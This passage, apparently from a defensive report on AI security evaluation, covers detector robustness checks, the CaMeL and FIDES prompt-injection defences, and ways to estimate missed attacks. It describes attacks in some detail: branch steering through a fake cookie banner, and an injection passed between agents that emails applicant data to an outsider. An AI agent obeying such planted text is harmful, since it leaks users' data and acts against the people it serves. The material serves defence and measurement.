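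At least one accepted picture lies within ε/2 of the altered one, because the original x does. Any such picture is at most ε from x, since the altered picture is itself at most ε/2 from x. The detector is robust over that whole distance, so the label must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

The search could take longer than the age of the universe, so nobody would build this classifier. Its value is as a test of plausibility. For a detector with published error rates, Tramèr uses the bound

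robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate − ordinary error rate.

A vendor might report that its CIFAR-10 detector misses 5 percent of attacks that make changes of up to 16 steps, has a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, and protects a classifier that gets 6.4 percent of unaltered pictures wrong. Subtracting these three error rates from 100 percent gives the bound, so the vendor is implicitly claiming a classifier that is 86.6 percent robust to changes of up to eight steps. The best classifier on the leaderboard reaches 75.28 percent. Either the vendor has made a breakthrough on a problem that researchers have worked on for over a decade, or it tested the detector against weak attacks.

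Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. One detector by Miller and colleagues implied 75 percent robust accuracy at an L2 distance where the best classifier reached 30 percent. The Mahalanobis detector described earlier implied 81 percent, compared with 59 percent for the best classifier, and feature squeezing implied 67 percent, compared with 54 percent. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and Carlini and Wagner had already defeated some of them.

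Tramèr considers it unlikely, though possible, that slow classifiers are much more robust than fast ones, which would make the implied results unremarkable. A shortage of training data seems to limit robustness more than a shortage of computation does, and the construction uses no extra data. Results with proofs also fit the theory. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39 percent at four steps, and a separately developed detector had 37 percent at eight. Adding a detector therefore seems to roughly double the distance a defence can cover, which is useful but far less than many developers claimed.

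The check requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the total distance covered by two changes in a row is never more than the sum of their separate distances. The usual measure for stickers, the size of the altered patch, does not obey it, because a single patch covering two small patches in opposite corners is much larger than the two combined. The check does not help with the email assistant either, because the attacker writes the whole message and there is no harmless original to measure a distance from.

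### Restricting what untrusted text can cause

For agents, developers can offer a different kind of guarantee, which doesn't require anything to recognise an attack. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs that follow the principle Willison endorses, that untrusted text must not trigger consequential actions. These are four of them:

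| Design | Role of untrusted text | What an attacker can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | The choice of action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | Text fills in the content of steps chosen beforehand | The content, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model gives one restricted answer per document, such as yes or no | The answer for the attacker's own document |
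| Dual model | A model without tools processes the text | The text that this model returns |

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, expresses the plan in the dual-model design as a computer program. Suppose an employee asks the email assistant to summarise today's invoices and send the summary to the accounts department. A planning model receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the invoices, has them summarised and sends the summary to accounts. A "quarantined" model without tools reads the invoices and writes the summary. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program, records where each piece of data came from and checks every action against the company's policies.

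If an invoice contains an instruction to forward a customer file to a stranger, the quarantined model may well follow it, but that model can't send anything. The planning model never receives the instruction, so it can't add the step. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity, because outsiders cannot change which actions the program contains. The policies add protection within the plan, for example by allowing confidential data to go only to employees.

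*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a more flexible system, FIDES, which chooses one action at a time. It labels all data as trusted or untrusted and as confidential or public, and gives each result the most restrictive labels of the data used to produce it. Software then blocks forbidden combinations, such as emailing an outside address after reading an untrusted message. FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark when it had suitable policies, but attacks succeeded without the policy checks, so its security depends on someone writing good policies.

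### How many tasks the guarantees cost

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks vary widely. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks that one agent divides among several others. Task success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks.

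The most extreme result is in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), where CaMeL let no attacks succeed but completed no tasks with any of the four models tested. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53 percent. Li and colleagues designed all 60 tasks so that the agent would discover necessary steps only along the way, such as having to log in before paying. CaMeL writes its plan beforehand, so the plan can't include these steps. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are like this, so results on AgentDojo are weak evidence of how a defence performs on open-ended work.

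The loss of performance therefore depends mainly on whether a task can be planned in advance. Better models should help where the hard part is writing a good program, and the smaller losses for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 suggest that they do. Better models may also foresee more of the situations that could arise during a task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Its planning model writes a long program with branches for situations that might arise, such as a cookie banner covering the page. Agents using this method kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading unprotected agents.

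### Attacks the guarantees leave open

False content, as in Barracuda's case, is the most important gap for the email company. CaMeL would still send the summary to the right person, but the summary would contain the wrong bank account. A policy could require a warning next to anything that came from outside, but somebody would have to notice it, so the company would still need to phone its vendors.

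Attackers can also influence which branch of a plan the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The agent's plan tells it to close cookie banners, so it clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site without departing from the plan. They tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking another model for a second opinion, but then developed attacks on both checks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes giving each branch a list of permitted sites and tools before the agent starts. The agent could still click on the false banner, but it could not go to an unlisted site.

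CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents give each other instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent correctly treated the summary as untrusted, but then pasted it into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model took the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. Passing instructions and data separately prevents this, because no planning model then reads the data.

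In the larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and never with the separate channels. The test used a fixed set of attacks, none of which succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so it can't show any benefit for that model. The case for the design is that the planning model never reads the attacker's text, and the test mainly checks that the software works as assumed in that argument.

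A programming mistake could invalidate that argument. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that some features of the restricted Python used for CaMeL's programs make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a simpler, purpose-built language. The guarantee also depends on the user's request being trustworthy, so it doesn't protect an employee who pastes an attacker's text into the request.

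### Small changes and real attackers

The usual objection to robust accuracy is that real attackers rarely make tiny, exact changes to pixels. The phishing pages described earlier used simple edits, and a sticker on a road sign makes a large change. A sticker that turns 1,000 white pixels black changes the image by an L2 distance of about 55, nearly 50 times the radius in the worked example. Neither a certificate nor a high RobustBench score provides any assurance against such a sticker.

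RobustBench argues in response that resistance to small changes has proved useful in other ways, such as making classifiers easier to interpret and helping them resist some other kinds of alteration. This is a better reason to do the research than to buy a particular classifier, because the classifiers trained against pixel changes in the study by Kaufmann and colleagues still did badly on most unforeseen attacks.

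A low score is more informative than a high one. An attacker who can make any change of up to eight steps, and others, will do at least as well as one limited to eight steps, so 75.28 percent is an upper bound on accuracy for every threat model that includes those changes. It is not a bound for an attacker who can only put stickers on signs, because most of the small changes are unavailable to them. Certificates also have the advantage that no future attack within the radius can lower them.

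The objection doesn't apply to CaMeL, which sets no limit on how an attacker may word an email. The email company could use it for requests that can be planned in advance, such as sending a summary to accounts. A request like "do whatever the supplier's email asks" can't be planned without reading the email, so the company could require a person to approve each action.

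## Estimating missed attacks in live traffic

Once the email assistant is in service, nobody has a list of the attacks it receives. The company could count the attacks its detector missed in testing because it had chosen the attack messages itself. In live mail, staff check the few messages the detector flags, but almost nobody reads the huge number it doesn't flag.

It is tempting to calculate a detection rate from the logs anyway, by dividing the confirmed attacks that set off an alarm by all confirmed attacks. The result is too high because most missed attacks never get confirmed. If D is the true detection rate and r is the share of missed attacks that somebody later discovers,

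apparent detection rate = D / (D + r·(1 − D)).

If people discover only one in five of the attacks a detector misses, a detector that flags 80 percent of attacks appears to flag 95 percent. If the company stops looking for misses and discovers none, the apparent rate rises to 100 percent. A manager whose bonus depends on this figure therefore has an incentive not to look.

### Reading a sample of the unflagged mail

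The most direct way to estimate missed attacks is to read a random sample of unflagged messages. Suppose the detector flags 95 of the day's 100 attacks and 0.1 percent of harmless messages. Five attacks remain among about 999,000 unflagged messages, so a reviewer must read about 200,000 messages on average to find each missed attack. At ten seconds a message, that takes one person about 70 working days.

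Smaller samples leave the detection rate very uncertain. If the reviewer reads 10,000 messages and finds no attacks, the true rate of missed attacks could still be up to 0.03 percent by the rule of three, or about 300 a day. With 95 attacks flagged, the detection rate could be anywhere from 24 to 100 percent. To support a detection rate of at least 95 percent, the reviewer would have to read about 600,000 messages without finding an attack. A language model could read them for $600 at the price assumed earlier, but it would be another detector, with its own misses and false alarms.

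Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on messages that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 9,000 of the day's unflagged messages fall in this band and contain three of the five missed attacks. A reviewer would find one miss per 3,000 messages there. To estimate the total number of misses, the company then has to give each attack found a weight:

estimated misses = sum, over the attacks found, of 1 / (chance that a reviewer read that message).

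Over 30 days, the reviewers might read one in ten of the 270,000 messages in the band and 3,000 of the other 29.7 million, which would take about 83 hours. The band contains 90 missed attacks. The reviewers would find nine of them on average, and each would count as ten, for a correct estimate of 90. The rest of the mail contains 60 missed attacks, but the chance of finding at least one is 0.6 percent. If the reviewers find none there, they will estimate about 90 misses in total instead of 150. If they find one, it will add 9,900 to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average over very many months, but in any one month it will be too low or far too high.

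Sampling near the threshold therefore works well for attacks with borderline scores. It misses those that the detector scores as clearly harmless, which are likely to include new techniques.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial phishing detector with the same blind spot. The detector scores how closely a web page resembles the sites of well-known brands. It treats high-scoring pages as phishing and low-scoring pages as harmless, and sends those in between to security staff, whose decisions help to improve it. Staff don't review low-scoring pages, so they learn nothing about the phishing pages among them.

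### Planted attacks, decoys and reports

The company can also plant known attacks in its live mail, targeting a dummy file so that a successful attack does no harm. Unlike a laboratory test, this exposes faults such as a detector that times out at busy hours. If the company plants 20 attacks a day for 30 days and the detector flags 570 of the 600, its estimated detection rate is 95 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 93.0 to 96.5 percent. As with any static test, the estimate applies only to attacks like the planted ones.

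The company can also use planted attacks to estimate how many attacks the reviewers miss. If it adds 20 to the sample of unflagged mail and the reviewers recognise 16, they probably miss about one in five real attacks. The company can then divide the number of real attacks they find by 0.8 to estimate how many the sample contains. This assumes that real attacks are as easy to recognise as planted ones.

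A decoy is a mailbox or assistant that looks real but has no real users. Honest people have little reason to write to it, so attacks make up a much larger share of its mail than of live traffic, and staff can read every message. Suppose 40 injections reach the company's decoys in a month and the detector flags 34. That gives a detection rate of 85 percent, with an interval of 71 to 93 percent. The method assumes that attackers treat decoys like real targets. This holds for someone who sends the same injection to every address on a list, but a fraudster who studies the company and imitates one of its vendors will probably write only to the accounts department.

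Investigators can start from the harm instead. When a vendor complains about a missing payment, investigators can trace it back to the summary and then to the email that corrupted it. This can reveal attacks that the detector scored as harmless, but only if they succeeded and had a noticeable effect. People usually notice a missing payment within weeks but may never notice that a file was stolen.

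Tracing also requires the right records. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what an incident report on an AI agent should contain. They recommend recording tool use, memory reads and writes, and how agents delegate tasks to one another. The EU's AI Act requires logs, kept for at least six months, but does not specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that six months may also be too short for an attack that plants its instructions gradually, because the first logs could be gone before anyone recognises the attack.

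Employees' reports cost little and can arrive within minutes, but they over-represent clumsy attacks. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people screenshots of websites, including real phishing pages that had got past the detector's stricter threshold, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Participants easily recognised some of these pages, but others deceived almost everyone, including IT experts. Hidden injections are even harder to report, because the employee who reads the summary may see nothing suspicious.

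### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, works with two detectors that process the same mail. Suppose staff check all the alarms and find that detector A caught 80 real attacks, detector B caught 60, and 50 of these were the same. Then

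estimated total = (A's attacks × B's attacks) / attacks found by both = 80 × 60 / 50 = 96.

If the 60 attacks that detector B caught are a fair sample of all attacks, the share that detector A also caught estimates A's detection rate. A caught 50 of those 60, or 83 percent. It caught 80 attacks in total, which implies that there were about 96 attacks. The two detectors caught 90 different attacks between them, so about six escaped both. With only 60 attacks in B's sample, the interval for A's rate is 72 to 91 percent.

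Now suppose another 40 attacks used a technique that neither detector can recognise. The true total is then 136, and A's detection rate is 80/136, or about 59 percent, which is well outside the interval. The counts of 80, 60 and 50 have not changed, so the error cannot be detected from them. Collecting more data of the same kind would narrow the interval but would not correct the estimate.

Milder forms of dependence also bias the result. Two guard models trained on similar attacks will tend to catch the same ones, which makes the estimated total too low and both estimated detection rates too high. If the detectors specialise in different attacks, the overlap will be small and the estimated total too high. A third detector lets the analyst estimate some of this dependence, but the total will still omit attacks that none of the three can detect.

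The second detector should therefore use different evidence, even if it is worse overall. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes such a detector for jailbreaks. It separates the suspected trick from the harmful request, combines the trick with other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it missed 4.1 percent of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2 percent for the paper's main detector, but it found some unfamiliar attacks that the main detector missed.

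Security researchers have used capture-recapture on real attacks for many years. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) compared two collections of phishing reports over 80 days and grouped phishing sites that behaved alike into scams. It estimated that the two collections had captured about 40 percent of scams but 80 percent of the blocks of 256 internet addresses involved, so counting address blocks instead of scams doubled the apparent coverage. It also warned that reports may favour certain kinds of phishing, which would violate the assumption of a fair sample.

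### What real attackers do

The best-known field evidence comes from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example made with gradients. They then studied data from a security company's phishing detector, which in July 2022 alone could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages. (NIST's summary of the study gives 4,600.) Experts had to sort these pages by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. A small part of the rest contained the simple edits mentioned earlier, which attackers had known for decades.

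This is good evidence that simple attacks can trouble a modern detector. It does not show how often attacks get through, because the sample included only pages the detector was uncertain about. A sophisticated attack that the detector confidently classified as harmless would have been left out. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the absence of gradient attacks.

They also describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers stop large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. Reportedly, only a small portion of malicious actions get past the whole system, and those take great effort. Estimating that portion depends on recognising the actions that got past, so Facebook faces the same problem as the email company.

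Surveys can reach incidents that companies never publish. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had experienced a circumvention of their AI systems. Twenty-four, or 17.3 percent, said yes, and their descriptions break down as follows:

| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion of a model | 3 |
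| Poisoning of training data | 2 |
| Data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Other conventional security problem | 4 |
| No usable description | 9 |

Only five replies, or 3.6 percent of the sample, clearly concerned machine learning. The respondents who described two of the evasions doubted that they were deliberate. One of the poisoning cases was unusual in that workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and sabotaged the labels.

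The survey shows that such attacks happen outside laboratories. But 3.6 percent is a share of survey respondents, mostly recruited through personal contacts and online communities, and it can't be converted into a share of systems or messages. Respondents could also report only the attacks they had noticed, so a company with no monitoring could have been attacked and reported nothing.

Collections of incidents have a similar weakness. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combined earlier reports with new ones and arrived at 32 AI security incidents. Many resulted from a failure to follow ordinary good practice in security and privacy, which helps in deciding what to fix first, but we can't calculate a frequency without knowing how many systems were at risk. Pustozerova and colleagues still found relatively few documented incidents in 2026, and attribute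 this partly to attackers' preference for cheaper methods such as ordinary phishing and stolen passwords.

### Prompt injection on the live web

Web pages are easier to study than private email because anyone can collect them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 web archive for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections and found 27,860 matches. More than half of the matches were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. Manual checks showed that 12,075 were real injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts (roughly, websites), or about one page in 124,000.

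Few of these injections resemble the attacks that worry the email company. Site owners had written about 80 percent of those in the archive, often to discourage AI systems from copying their content. Khodayari and colleagues added injections from two other search services, and only 13 of the combined 15,387 tried to steal data. Prevalence therefore depends heavily on whether a company counts site owners' attempts to deter copying as attacks.

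The one-in-124,000 figure is a lower bound for the pages searched, because a search for known phrases cannot find an injection that uses other words. Khodayari and colleagues also report that 54 templates account for 95 percent of the injections, and that 99 percent try to replace the model's task. But many of the search phrases are themselves instructions to replace the task, so injections in the wild are probably more varied than the sample. The search would miss, for example, a page that simply states a false bank account number.

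They also tested how often models followed these injections when summarising a page. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, smaller models followed them up to 8 percent of the time when given plain text. The rate was 0.2 to 1.1 percent when the input preserved the page's structure. These rates apply to typical injections found by the search, most of which were crude, and not to an injection written for a particular assistant.

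Google published a similar study in April 2026, using pattern matching, then a language model and finally human reviewers. It found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. The few attempts to steal data were unsophisticated. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the counts, so it is unclear whether this rise could be chance. An increase from 25 to 33 easily could be, unlike one from 2,500 to 3,300. The archive leaves out most social media, so attacks there would not affect the trend.

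The email company cannot learn from any of these studies how many injections it receives, because its attackers can choose whom to write to and private mail does not appear in a web archive. It would have to replace the running example's 100 attacks a day with its own estimate.

### Why a detection rate needs a date

An estimate from live traffic also goes out of date, partly because attackers adapt to the detector. Suppose 90 of the day's 100 attacks use a technique that the detector always flags and ten use one that it never flags, so the detection rate is 90 percent. If the attackers using the first technique notice that their messages fail and switch to the second, the rate falls to zero even though the detector hasn't changed.

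Piet and colleagues measured a slower decline. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month and did not update it. Over nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent. Its detection rate, the measure used in the company's target, therefore fell from 99.8 to 94.5 percent.

Weekly retraining largely prevented this, even without new human labels. The researchers trained the detector on its own labels for each week's prompts, treating them as correct. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, this cut the miss rate from 4 to 0.3 percent. It worked because jailbreaks changed gradually, so the detector could label most new versions correctly. A completely new attack would enter the training data labelled "harmless", and retraining could then reinforce the error.

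The experiment is a limited guide to live traffic. Piet and colleagues could not use a provider's real traffic for privacy reasons. They used votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to estimate when some jailbreaks were in circulation, and assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector. Real detectors may therefore deteriorate faster than in the experiment, or in sudden steps.

The company should report every rate with the period and detector version, for example "95 percent of 600 planted attacks detected, 1 to 30 November, version 14". The period should be long enough for a precise estimate but short enough to show a change. If detection suddenly falls from 95 to 75 percent, a 28-day average will still be 90 percent a week later.

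How confirmed attacks are discovered is a better warning sign than the number of alarms. If the share found through employees' reports and traced losses rises from 5 to 15 percent, the detector is probably getting worse, unless the company has just encouraged employees to report more. A fall in alarms for real attacks from 95 a day to 60 is harder to interpret, because the attackers may have given up or found a way through.

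### Time to discovery and time to repair

Since some attacks will always get through, the company should also track how long each weakness stays open. Time to discovery runs from the first missed attack until somebody recognises it. Time to repair runs from then until the defence stops that attack and new variants of it. If attackers use a technique at a steady rate and the detector misses it every time,

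missed attacks = attacks per day × (days to discovery + days to repair).

If ten attacks a day get past the detector, and the flaw takes 20 days to discover and two more to repair, the detector misses 220 attacks. If one in five of those works, 44 succeed. Halving the repair time would prevent ten of the 220 misses, while halving the time to discovery would prevent 100.

An average can hide the slowest cases. *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* found that the time taken to remove phishing sites roughly followed a lognormal distribution, in which most times are short but a few are very long. For example, if repair times follow a lognormal distribution where half of repairs take a day or less and the average is about three days, one in 20 takes 12 days or more. The company should report the median and the slowest 5 percent, along with any repairs still unfinished. It should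 also warn that discovery times leave out attacks nobody has discovered yet. If it calculates discovery times at the end of April for attacks that began in March, none can be longer than two months.

Developers can repair a defence quickly once they have an example of a successful attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with six jailbreak strategies against three language models protected by a guard model. They took one successful example of each strategy, used a language model to write 1,000 similar attacks per strategy, and retrained the guard on these together with harmless requests. Attack success fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks using the same strategies, and by more than 15 on variants the defence had not encountered. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

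Repairs that used automatically written text patterns also worked well against the original strategies, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants than the other method did. A company that tested only on the reported attack could not tell the two methods apart.

A persistent attacker could still succeed after a 15-fold reduction. A variant that used to work 30 percent of the time would still work 2 percent of the time, giving an attacker a 64 percent chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts. Peng and colleagues also fixed the variants beforehand, so their attackers did not respond to the retrained guard. They assume, too, that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered. In the email company example, this discovery takes 20 days, and faster retraining would not shorten it.
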